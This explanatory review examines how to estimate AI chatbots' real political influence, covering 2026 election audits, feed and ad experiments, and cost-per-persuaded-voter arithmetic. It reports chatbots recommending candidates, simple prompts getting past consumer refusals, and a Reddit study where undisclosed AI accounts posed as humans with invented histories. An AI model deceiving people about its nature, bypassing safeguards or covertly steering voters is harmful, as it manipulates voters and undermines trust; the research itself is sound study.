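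A chatbot's measured effect depends on what it is compared with. Control groups in persuasion experiments talk about unrelated topics such as cats or recycling, but someone who couldn't ask a chatbot about vaccines would probably look them up elsewhere. If a chatbot moves people's beliefs by 5 points compared with doing nothing, and a search engine would have moved them by 4, then the chatbot adds only 1 point among people who would otherwise have searched. An experiment with an unrelated conversation as its control would measure the full 5 points.

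People can also learn a lot from a chatbot without changing their preferences. Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments by Semra Sevi and colleagues with nearly 2,900 voters under 35 who had no party affiliation. Their chatbot was designed to be neutral and explained where the parties stood on the issues each person cared about. Knowledge of the parties' positions on those issues rose by about 13 percentage points, but party preference and voting intention hardly changed. In the UK study of 707 issues, however, Hackenburg and colleagues found that models told to use facts were among the most persuasive. Facts chosen to support one side may persuade people more than facts about both sides. But the two studies also differ in many other ways, including country, age group and outcome, so this comparison is only suggestive.

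### What voters asked in 2026, and what they got

In October 2026, researchers at Yale University had about 2,500 people talk with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and let them choose what to ask. The participants lived in 35 states with Senate races and used chatbots at least once a week. Most wanted basic information, such as who was running, but 36% asked for help choosing a candidate, the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports. When people asked for a pick without describing their own views, only Grok gave one with any regularity, in 14% of conversations. After people shared their views, ChatGPT suggested a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%, with Grok and Gemini in between.

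These are rates of recommendation, and the study did not establish whether the recommendations changed anyone's vote. Someone who lists conservative positions and is told that the Republican fits them best may have planned to vote Republican anyway.

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a study from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, counts two outright recommendations in 576 ChatGPT answers to requests for voting advice, or 0.3%. In the last days before the vote, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races installed a browser extension that sent a fixed set of questions through their own accounts.

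Differences in how the two studies asked for advice probably explain most of this gap. Princeton's extension sent a single message that named one priority, such as the cost of living. Yale's participants could keep talking, and the chatbot could ask about their views before suggesting anyone. Those who shared their views also chose to do so, and may have pressed harder for an answer. A company's safeguards can evidently work against one direct question but fail over a longer conversation, so a test with single questions would miss most of the advice that persistent users get.

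The product also changed within two weeks. The Princeton team repeated its audit from 11 to 14 November, changing the voting questions to ask whom people should have voted for. CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that ChatGPT now named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, mostly a Democrat. Before the election, 78% of the answers to voting questions had cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit whose official voting information OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, but none did afterwards. The researchers can't tell whether the end of the election or the past tense caused these changes. Either way, an experiment on ChatGPT's influence in the first days of November would have tested a product that gave different answers by mid-month.

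The audit also measured how far ChatGPT adapts to its user. Participants sent every question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off, and two AI models rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans). Before the election, turning memory on moved answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or slightly less than 0.1 points. In 19% of comparisons, it moved the answer at least one point towards the user's party, but in 14% it moved the answer at least one point away. Most of the variation between answers was therefore unrelated to the user's politics.

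Chatbots in persuasion experiments often argue against the participant's view, and the largest effects come from people who disagree at the start. An assistant that leans slightly towards its user's views has few such people to persuade, but it could still make users surer of what they already believed. Rafael Batista, a behavioural researcher at Johns Hopkins University, expressed this worry to NPR.

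A slant that everyone receives matters more for the electorate as a whole than a personal one. On news questions that CITP asked both before and after the election, the answers favoured the Democratic side by about 0.9 points on average, around ten times the personal shift. Personal shifts towards opposite parties also partly cancel out in a national total. But these scores come from AI judges, which may rate an accurate answer as slanted if the news is bad for one side.

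Researchers often test a model through its API, which gives software direct access to it, because this is easier than using real accounts. How well such tests represent the consumer product is in dispute. A team led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh used the API to make models name one candidate in each of nearly 500 US election races. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok at first declined the same question, but Parikh said that simple prompts got past the refusals and produced largely the same picks.

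Another group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, found that Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three questions about voting procedures. Anthropic objected that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the API. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), the group said it had compared the API with the website and found similar results. The two disputes are compatible because a refusal to name a candidate can come from instructions that exist only in the app, while a wrong registration deadline may come from the model itself or from the pages it finds.

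Candidates can influence the pages that chatbots draw on. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* describes a candidate for a transit board in the Denver area who found that chatbots did not recognise his election. He got profiles for himself and his opponents onto the election website Ballotpedia so that the site would list the contest. A survey experiment that gives a model a fixed brief excludes this kind of influence, which reaches voters through an assistant meant to be neutral.

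### How many people ask

Chatbots are now common in the United States, but few people use them for election information. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026 and 24% did so daily. In mid-October, Pew's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) put the share using them for information about that year's elections at 8%. Of this group, 76% wanted to know where candidates stood and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote.

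Other surveys give higher figures because their questions are broader. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) found in May that 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56% of adults said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% did at least occasionally. UK AISI found that 13% of eligible voters used chatbots during the UK's 2024 election for information relevant to their choice. AI-written summaries in search results may reach the most people, including those who never open a chatbot. CITP cites a figure that 65% of Americans say they see such summaries at least sometimes.

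Yale's 36% is not comparable with Pew's 3% because the Yale researchers recruited regular users and gave them an occasion to ask. The Yale figure measures what such people do when they are already using a chatbot shortly before an election, and provides little evidence of how often that situation arises.

The shares are even smaller in company records, because these count conversations instead of people. Anthropic analysed 250,000 US conversations with Claude, dated to 21–27 September by Financial Express' *Claude will answer ‘Where do I vote?’ and deliver election results* (2026). About 5.75% touched on politics, policy or social issues, 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and in 0.01% users asked for a recommendation on how to vote, according to CNA's *Anthropic to add US voting information to Claude before midterms*. That last share is about 25 conversations.

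Pew's survey counts anyone who asked for voting advice even once, however many other conversations they had that autumn. If every user had 300 conversations during the campaign and nobody asked for voting advice twice, 0.01% of conversations would correspond to 3% of users. The two sources could therefore agree, though Claude's users are probably not typical and the sample of conversations came from a week well before the election.

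The definition of a political conversation also matters. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* classes only about half a percent of US conversations as political, and only 3% of those ended in advice or a recommendation. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that information seeking, writing and work on documents made up 89.5% of what users wrote in political conversations. Much of this concerned dealings with public institutions. Under this definition, someone who wants help with a benefits form is having a political conversation, though there may be nothing in it to persuade them of.

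### Feeds that change the mix of posts

A social media feed ranks posts written by other people, so the treatment in a feed experiment is the ranking rule. During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to randomise this rule for consenting users. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. For three months, some of them saw the newest posts first instead of the usual algorithm's selection. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, while uncivil posts became rarer on Facebook. Their political knowledge, polarisation and other main attitudes did not detectably change.

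In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut exposure to posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third for part of a sample of 23,377 Facebook users. None of the eight attitudes they measured changed detectably.

During part of the Meta studies, the control group saw feeds that were ranked differently from usual. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi et al., 2024) showed that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, which cut the share of misinformation in users' feeds by at least 24%. The comparison was still fair for those weeks, but its results may not apply to the algorithm that Meta ran at other times.

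*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on X that was run without the platform's help. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 users installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved these posts down the feed for some people and up for others. After ten days, feelings about the opposing party had shifted by slightly more than 2 points on a 0–100 scale, becoming warmer among people who saw fewer such posts and colder among those who saw more.

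Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own ranking in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Moving in the other direction had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the researchers switched it off.

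This asymmetry may explain part of the contrast with the Meta studies, which removed the algorithm for people who had used it for years. If an algorithm changes whom people follow, or has already changed what they think, removing it for a few months will not undo its influence. Finding no effect from removing the algorithm is therefore weak evidence that introducing it had no effect.

The results also differ less than the headlines suggested. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of about 0.12 standard deviations or more. On a 0–100 scale where answers have a standard deviation of 25, that is 3 points, so their experiment could have missed a shift as large as the one Piccardi and colleagues found. The interventions differed too. Moving hostile posts up or down changes one feature of the feed, whereas chronological order changed many at once, and some of those changes may have offset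 each other.

All these experiments tested a way of ranking posts over days or weeks, so none of them measured how persuasive a single post is. Someone who reads 100 posts a day sees 1,000 in ten days, and the 2-point shift on X came from changing that whole mix. Dividing the shift by the number of posts the extension moved would give a figure with no practical meaning, since a few posts may have caused the whole shift. A survey experiment can measure the effect of one post, but not what happens when that post leads someone to follow its author for the next year.

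### Advertisements that find different people

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a budget and a target audience, but the platform decides who in that audience sees the advertisement. For each available ad space, it runs an automatic auction that takes into account each advertiser's bid and an estimate of how likely the user is to respond. Two advertisements with identical targets and budgets can therefore reach quite different people.

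In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues requested the same audience on Facebook for advertisements for different jobs. In the most extreme cases, Facebook showed advertisements for lumber jobs to an audience that was 90% male and those for supermarket cashiers to one that was 85% female. In *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2021), Ali and colleagues found that Facebook also charged political advertisers more to reach users whose politics it judged to be at odds with the advertisement.

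Algorithmic ad delivery undermines the A/B test, the most convenient experiment in advertising. The platform splits the target audience at random into two halves and assigns each half a different version of an advertisement. The halves are alike, but the people who see each version may not be, because the algorithm selects viewers separately within each half. Braun and Schwartz (2025) call this problem divergent delivery in *Where A/B Testing Goes Wrong*.

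Suppose a candidate tests advertisement A, about pensions, against advertisement B, about rents. A is more persuasive than B by 1 percentage point among both young and older people. The algorithm predicts that pensions will interest older people and rents will interest young people, so it shows A mainly to older people and B mainly to young people.

| | Effect on young people (pp) | Effect on older people (pp) | Share of viewers who are young | Average effect among viewers (pp) |
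|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement A | 4 | 2 | 20% | 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4 |
| Advertisement B | 3 | 1 | 80% | 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 |

B wins the test even though A would persuade everyone better. If both had reached equal numbers of young and older people, A's average effect would have been 3 percentage points and B's would have been 2.

Reporting the results by age would reveal the mistake here, but real delivery algorithms use many traits that the advertiser never sees. Comparing everyone in the two halves, including people who saw neither advertisement, would not help either. If each version reaches a tenth of its half, the average effects become 0.24 and 0.26 pp, and B still has the larger effect. This correctly shows which advertisement does more when this platform delivers it, which may be all a campaign needs to know if it intends to keep buying there. A campaign that wants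 to print the winning argument on a leaflet, or to learn what voters find convincing, would draw the wrong conclusion.

In a survey experiment, the researchers rather than the platform decide who sees each message, so the results are better for measuring the effect of a message but worse for measuring the effect of a campaign. In the Florida trial, a larger share of viewers finished the advertisement about armed teachers than the one about a school lockdown. Facebook may have found a more interested audience for the first advertisement. If so, the difference in completion rates partly reflects who saw each advertisement. The trial's main comparison avoided this problem because the researchers randomised whole ZIP codes and counted everyone's votes.

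### Withholding, encouraging and linking

To measure a deployed system's influence, researchers have to vary the system or people's use of it. The most direct way is a holdout, in which a company withholds a feature from a random group of users and compares them with everyone else. For example, a chatbot company could turn off memory for a random 1% of accounts and survey both groups after an election.

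Outsiders can test the influence of a whole platform by paying a random group of users to leave it. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) did this in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. A random part of each sample deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the vote. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced reported votes for Trump, but the estimate did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

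Holdouts need very large samples, because most users never use the feature for the purpose in question. Suppose that 8% of a chatbot's users ask it about an election and that this moves their support for a candidate by 2 points on a 0–100 scale. The average effect across all users is then 0.08 × 2 = 0.16 points. If answers have a standard deviation of 25, an 80% chance of detecting the effect requires about

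2 × 25² × (2.8/0.16)² ≈ 383,000 people per group

Asking everyone's opinion beforehand might reduce the number of participants needed to a quarter. All of them would have to answer a survey, because a company's own records include clicks but not opinions. If the researchers could restrict the study to people who were going to ask about the election, they would need only about 2,450 per group. They would have to identify these people from their behavior before the trial, because the feature itself may affect who asks.

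The feature can also influence people in the holdout group indirectly, because they still talk to friends who have it and campaigns still write web pages for chatbots to read. These spillovers make the two groups more alike, so comparing them would understate the feature's influence. And as the X experiment showed, removing a feature from existing users may reveal little about the effect it had when it was introduced.

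Where withholding a service is impossible or unfair, researchers can randomly encourage people to use it, for instance with a message suggesting that they ask a chatbot about their local candidates. Some people in the control group will use it anyway, and many in the encouraged group will not. As long as the encouragement works only by increasing use, and discourages nobody,

effect of use = (mean outcome if encouraged − mean outcome if not) / (share using it if encouraged − share using it if not)

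Suppose encouragement raises use from 8% to 28% and raises average support for a ballot measure by 0.6 points. The effect of use is then 0.6/0.20 = 3 points. This calculation extends the earlier formula for people who accept an offer to cases where others can use the service without one.

The 3-point estimate applies only to the fifth of people who asked the chatbot because somebody suggested it. It does not measure the effect on the 8% who would have asked anyway, who matter most for estimating a chatbot's present influence. It is better suited to estimating what would happen if a company or a government promoted such use. The first condition can also fail. A message about local candidates may remind people that there is an election, and some will then read a newspaper. The formula would count the effect of that reading as an effect of the chatbot.

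This estimate is also imprecise. With 5,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25, the 0.6-point difference has a standard error of 0.5. Dividing by 0.20 raises the standard error to 2.5, so the 95% interval around the estimate of 3 points runs from about −2 to 8. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take more than 60,000 people in total.

*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that randomly assigning people to a chatbot identifies the effect of being assigned to it, not the effect of the conversation that follows or of anything in it. In the paper's example, a study assigns a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll to the same uncivil chatbot. They will have very different conversations, and the traits that shape what they say may also shape their opinions afterwards.

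To learn about content, researchers can ask people to share their conversation records and link these to surveys. The Princeton audit collected records but did not link them to surveys. Participants read every answer before sharing it and could hide any part, which protected their privacy but may have removed some of the most revealing passages. Only 160 people took part, and those willing to install such an extension are unlikely to be typical. Researchers also can't establish cause and effect from linked records alone. People who ask ChatGPT about a candidate and later vote for that candidate may have asked because they already liked what they had heard. The records are much more useful when combined with a holdout or an encouragement, because researchers can then see which answers changed when the feature did.

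Companies hold far larger records but rarely let outsiders examine them. Anthropic has given teams at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR an analysis of roughly 250,000 conversations each. It limited its rights of review to matters such as privacy, confidential information and accuracy. The researchers received summaries of groups of similar conversations, and for Stanford's project Anthropic removed or redacted groups that covered 4.28% of conversations. These may not be a random sample, so if very few conversations concern the subject of interest, as with requests for voting advice, the cut could remove many of them. The summaries also do not measure what users later thought or did.

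Consent is hardest to obtain when knowing about the study would change people's behaviour. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Neither users nor moderators knew about the experiment. The accounts passed for human, and some invented personal histories, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. After the researchers told the moderators in spring 2025, the study drew an outcry, Reddit threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish.

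According to the researchers' draft, the AI comments earned the marks that forum members award to arguments that have changed their view three to six times as often as human comments did. Members gave these marks unprompted and for their own reasons, which makes them an unusually natural outcome. But the researchers randomised only which version of the AI replied to a post, not whether a human or an AI did, so the comparison with humans is much weaker than the one between versions. Members of this forum have also asked to be persuaded, which few people on social media do.

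The university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to respect the platform's rules. Asking each person for consent just before an AI replied would have undermined the experiment, but researchers can ask for general consent weeks earlier, as the Meta studies did, and explain the details afterwards. However, only people who agree to experiments then take part, which brings back some of the selection that a study in a natural setting is supposed to avoid.

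## Estimating real influence from a survey result

Experiments on real services are slow, expensive and rare. People who want to know how many minds an AI system could change therefore usually start from a survey effect and multiply it by estimates of everything the survey left out:

people moved = audience × share who engage × survey effect × deflator × share of the effect retained

The audience is everyone the persuader tries to reach. The deflator is the factor by which the survey effect shrinks in an ordinary setting, among people who engage. The result is the net number of people added to the persuader's side when it matters.

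Suppose a campaign for a ballot measure texts 10 million voters an invitation to chat with its bot, and 1% accept, which is close to the reply rates in the 2026 midterms. In a survey, the same conversation raised the share of people who support the measure by 10 percentage points. Suppose also that 40% of the effect remains by polling day, in line with the 36% to 42% that Hackenburg and colleagues found after a month in their UK study.

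| Step | Deflator of 1 | Deflator of 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| Voters contacted | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Hold the conversation (1%) | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Moved, at the survey's rate (10 pp) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Moved in an ordinary setting | 10,000 | 1,400 |
| Still moved on polling day (40%) | 4,000 | 560 |

If the conversation works as well as it did in the survey, the campaign gains 4,000 supporters. With a deflator of 0.14, it gains 560, or one for every 18,000 people it texted.

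The survey effect in this calculation has to be a change in the share of people who take one side, not an average shift on an attitude scale.

The deflator also shouldn't correct for something another factor already covers. Barabas and Jerit's 2010 results imply a deflator of roughly 0.65 for what people learned from the news. Their later newspaper experiment with Clifford implies one of 0.06 for opinions, but that figure already includes people who never opened the newspaper, so multiplying it by the share who engage would correct for those people twice.

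### Why action needs its own estimate

No single number can serve as a sixth factor that converts new supporters into signatures or votes, because the effects on attitudes and on behaviour showed no clear relationship across versions of a conversation. In the first of the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that models told to give information raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations and signing by about 12 percentage points. Models with other instructions raised support by only 0.07 standard deviations, but signing by about 13 percentage points.

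The information prompt increased signing by 12 pp and support by 0.20 standard deviations, or 60 pp of signing per standard deviation of support. The other prompts increased signing by 13 pp and support by 0.07 standard deviations, or about 186 pp per standard deviation. Applying the information prompt's rate to the other prompts would predict an increase in signing of about 4 pp (0.07 × 60), less than a third of the actual 13 pp.

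A safer method is to measure the act itself in the experiment and put that effect into the formula. The second petition study found a 19.7 pp effect on signing, so 100,000 conversations would produce 19,700 extra signatures at a deflator of 1 and about 2,760 at 0.14. The retention factor is not needed because people sign on the spot. But a deflator estimated for opinions may be badly wrong for signatures.

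### How the errors multiply

Each factor is uncertain, and multiplying them compounds the uncertainty. The next table gives a plausible range for each factor in the texting example. The retention figures come from the study of AI and expert humans, in which 14% remained after about ten months, and from another study, in which 57% remained after five weeks.

| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Share who engage | 0.5% | 2% |
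| Survey effect | 5 pp | 15 pp |
| Deflator | 1% | 60% |
| Share retained | 14% | 57% |

The campaign persuades about 4 people out of 10 million if every factor is at its low value, and about 10,000 if every factor is at its high value.

All four are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction at once. If the errors are independent, and each factor could be off by a multiple of k in either direction, the multiple K for the product is given by

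ln K = √(Σ (ln k)²)

The ranges in the table correspond to multiples of 2, 1.7, 7.7 and 2, so K is about 10. The estimate is then around 190 people, with a range of 18 to about 2,000. Knowing the deflator exactly would reduce K to about 3, while knowing the other three factors exactly would only reduce it to 7.7. One good field measurement of the deflator would therefore improve the forecast more than any number of further survey experiments.

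The share of people who engage is probably not independent of the effect on those who do. For instance, paying people to chat brings in more of them, but some will care only about the money, so a high share may coincide with a low effect.

A lopsided range also matters for risk planning. If deflators of 1%, 14% and 60% were equally likely, their average would be 25%, and the expected number of people moved in the first example would be 1,000 instead of 560.

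### What a persuaded voter costs

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete attempt so far to translate a survey effect into a campaign's budget. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) summarises the version of the study that a journal published in 2026.

The first of their two survey experiments had 5,150 participants in the published version, all from Prolific. Some talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. The chatbot told half of this group that it was an AI and posed to the other half as Nicole, a teacher from El Paso. Another group watched a three-minute video in which a real teacher made the same case, and a control group watched something unrelated.

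The chatbot and the video were equally persuasive. Both raised support by about 13 pp straight away and about 5 pp after five weeks, and it made no difference whether the chatbot claimed to be human. (These are the figures that Chen and colleagues carry into their cost estimates. Their appendix has larger effects for the college fees question, about 16 and 7 pp, and the smaller ones are close to the average of three related questions.)

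Three minutes is long for a campaign advertisement, so the second experiment used real advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues. It had 5,267 participants, and the chatbot now ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Averaged across the issues, the shares of people persuaded by the advertisements and the chatbot differed by 0.1 percentage points, well within the margin of error.

To find out what it costs to get someone to talk, the researchers then bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat. They spent $199.74 and reached 14,523 accounts. Of these, 650 clicked and 55 (about 0.4%) typed at least one message.

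A second campaign offered a $1 gift card. It reached 8,253 people, of whom 248 took part and 168 left an email address to claim the card. In 59% of the conversations, the person typed nothing. Only 102 people wrote at least one message, and 73 of them wrote two or more, so at least 66 of the gift cards went to people who had typed nothing.

The third option was to hire people on Prolific. If the survey's 5-percentage-point effect holds in full for everyone who has a conversation, the cost per persuaded person is the cost per conversation divided by 0.05.

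| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
| Meta, with a $1 gift card | $2.64 | $53 |
| Meta, unpaid | $3.68 | $74 |

These figures are from the preprint, and the published range is $48 to $75. The gift card figure counts everyone who typed at least one message as having had a conversation. Requiring at least two messages raises the figure to about $73.

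Chen and colleagues assumed that each showing of an advertisement cost 5 cents, based on the price of $50 per 1,000 showings that campaign professionals reported from the 2024 election. They also needed a deflator, because their participants had to watch the video and were told to pay attention. They asked 17 academics and campaign professionals to estimate the deflator, and 12 replied.

The question described a survey effect of 16 percentage points and asked what percentage of it would remain one day after people saw the video as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Chen and colleagues used the 1% figure, arguing that real campaigns often have minimal effects and that experts tend to overrate how well they judge what persuades people. At 1%, an advertisement's 5-point effect becomes 0.05 points, and persuading one person costs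 $0.05/0.0005 = $100.

The expert survey is weak evidence because it collected twelve people's opinions about one video, not measurements. The question gave 100%, 50%, 10% and 1% as example points on the scale, and the lowest answer was also 1%, so the wording may have influenced some of the experts. They had also already allowed for a day of fading, so multiplying their figure by a five-week effect counts that day twice and makes advertisements look slightly too expensive.

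### The same deflator for both

On these figures, chatbots cost less than advertisements, but this result depends on counting 1% of the advertisement's survey effect and 100% of the chatbot's. Chen and colleagues disclose both assumptions and warn that the second may favor chatbots. The next table shows the comparison under different assumptions.

| Deflator for ads | Deflator for chatbots | Cost per person, ads | Cost per person, chatbots |
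|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | $100 | $48–75 |
| 14% | 100% | $7 | $48–75 |
| 14% | 14% | $7 | $340–540 |
| 1% | 1% | $100 | $4,800–7,500 |
| 60% | 60% | $1.70 | $80–125 |

Using the median expert's estimate instead of the most pessimistic one makes advertisements several times cheaper than chatbots. If the same deflator applies to both, chatbots cost 48 to 75 times as much, whatever its value. The survey effects were the same, so the comparison then depends only on the price of a contact, which is 5 cents for an advertisement and at least $2.39 for a conversation.

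The deflator should probably be higher (closer to 1) for a chatbot than for an advertisement. People who cannot skip a YouTube advertisement can still look away, which may account for much of the shrinkage that the experts expected. People who type replies to a chatbot are paying at least some attention, and the cost per conversation already covers those who ignored the invitation. For people hired through Prolific, a deflator near 1 is reasonable, because the campaign would reproduce the experiment's conditions.

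The evidence from Meta is less encouraging. Chen and colleagues compared the transcripts and found that Prolific participants were more willing to engage than people who came through Meta. The typical survey participant wrote four messages, while 29 of the 102 people who talked in exchange for a gift card stopped after one.

If the experts' median for advertisements is right, no plausible adjustment from the survey to ordinary life makes chatbots cheaper. To match advertisements at $7, a conversation would have to work about seven times better in ordinary life than in the survey. Chatbots are cheaper only if advertisements lose nearly all of their effect and chatbots keep at least half of theirs.

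Advertisements may lose that much. Hewitt and colleagues assumed that television advertising costs about $200 per vote. At 5 cents a showing and a 5-point survey effect, that would imply a deflator of 0.5%, which is lower than any expert's answer. However, that price is for votes in elections, where people have strong loyalties, whereas Chen and colleagues count changes of opinion on one immigration policy as "votes". Their $100 could also be too high. Google's prices for such advertisements are $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 showings, which gives $5 to $16 per persuaded person even with a 1% deflator.

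Advertisements are also easier to scale up. According to YouTube, a month-long campaign could reach 42 million viewers. That would persuade 21,000 people at a deflator of 1% and 294,000 at 14%. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked with all of them would gain 5,500 supporters. Showing the gift card offer to 130 million adults on Meta would lead to 1.1 million conversations of two messages or more and persuade about 57,000 people, again if the survey effect held in full.

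### What newer models change

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, by three of the same researchers, repeated the comparison with newer systems, testing seven models on 19,145 people. The first of its two studies, in August 2025, compared Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 with an advertisement on immigration. All four models had larger effects than the advertisement, at 18.8 to 22.4 percentage points compared with 13.5.

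The minimum wage comparison is less direct. A technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers used the advertisement's effect from the earlier experiment and reweighted that sample to match the new one. The reweighting cut the effect from 9.7 to 5.9 percentage points, a large correction for two samples that differed only slightly.

| Issue and study | Chatbots (pp) | Advertisement (pp) |
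|---|---|---|
| Immigration, March 2025 | 20.3 | 19.1 |
| Immigration, August 2025 | 20.3 | 13.5 |
| Minimum wage, March 2025 | 12.5 | 9.7 |
| Minimum wage, August 2025 | 13.6 | 5.9 (reweighted) |
| Transgender rights, March 2025 | 6.0 | 9.8 |

The researchers conclude that recent gains in capability have made models substantially more persuasive, but the table supports this only weakly. On immigration, the newer chatbots had the same effect as the older one, and they beat the advertisement because its effect fell by 5.6 points. Chance does not easily explain a drop that large, and nobody has said what caused it. On the minimum wage, the chatbots improved by about 1 point, and most of their lead again comes from the advertisement's lower figure.

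The second study, in November 2025, had no advertisement for comparison. It found effects of 18.7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4, but all its participants initially disagreed with the chatbot.

If the August results are right, chatbots are between 1.5 times (20.3/13.5) and 2.3 times (13.6/5.9) as persuasive as the advertisements. On the original assumptions, that lowers the cost per person persuaded from $48–75 to about $21–50. With the experts' median applied to both, the cost falls from $340–540 to about $150–360, while the cost for advertisements stays at $7. These estimates assume the lead lasts five weeks, but the benchmark measured opinions only immediately after the conversation.

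Greater persuasiveness cannot close this gap, so the price of getting people to talk to the chatbot would have to fall. Even a chatbot that persuaded everyone it talked to would have an effect of at most 100 pp, about seven times that of the immigration advertisement, while each conversation costs 48 to 75 times as much as a showing of the advertisement.

### Whether exposure is the main limit

The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* applies this reasoning to online content in general. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. A message that persuades 1% of its 5 million viewers changes 50,000 minds, while one that is three times as persuasive but has only 100,000 viewers changes 3,000.

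In the chatbot data, participation varied far more than persuasiveness. The best model in the November study was 1.6 times as persuasive as the worst. The share of people who talked to a chatbot ranged from 0.4% of those who saw the unpaid invitation to nearly all of those who took part on Prolific, a more than 200-fold difference. In the petition experiments, changing the persuasion strategy made little difference to signing, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main bottleneck may be getting people to engage at all.

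Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect this bottleneck to last. They argue that AI is more likely to reinforce people's habits than to change them, so most people will still consume little political news, and lasting change in public opinion will remain difficult. The media researcher Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, adds that people avoid or discount information from sources they distrust, and expects them to treat chatbots the same way.

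These arguments explain why some messages have far more influence than others, but they don't show that a persuader should spend its next dollar on reach. Because the formula is a product, doubling the effect increases influence as much as doubling the audience. Doubling the audience usually about doubles the cost, whereas switching to a better model or script may cost almost nothing. Campaigns therefore test their advertisements even though the differences between them are modest.

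Exposure may not be a lasting limit, because a persuader that already has people's attention doesn't have to pay to recruit them. In Chen and colleagues' figures, running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation, the same as showing an advertisement once, and recruitment made up the rest of the cost. Without recruitment, and at a deflator of 14%, the cost per persuaded person would fall from several hundred dollars to $7, level with advertisements. Applying the benchmark's lead for newer models would lower it to $3 to $5.

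The company behind a popular assistant is in that position, as is anyone who gains control of one, but campaigns are not. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* warns of malicious actors who exploit people's reliance on assistants for political information. Nyhan and colleagues, who are otherwise sceptical, think some of AI's greatest political effects will come from governments that control its development and can build their preferred narratives into it.

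Repetition could raise the total further. Suppose an assistant has 10 million users, 8% of them discuss an election with it every week, and each conversation has a 10-point survey effect and a deflator of 14%. If 87% of the effect survives from one week to the next, the effect builds up to nearly eight times that of one conversation. The assistant would then move about 86,000 people, compared with 560 for the campaign that sent 10 million texts.

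Every input to that figure is a high estimate. The 8% comes from Pew's survey and covers anyone who had asked a chatbot about the 2026 elections, not only those who do so weekly. The calculation also assumes that the effects of repeated conversations add up. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of a short article or video clip can last up to a week, but concluded that testing whether the effects of repeated exposure accumulate would take an unrealistic number of participants.

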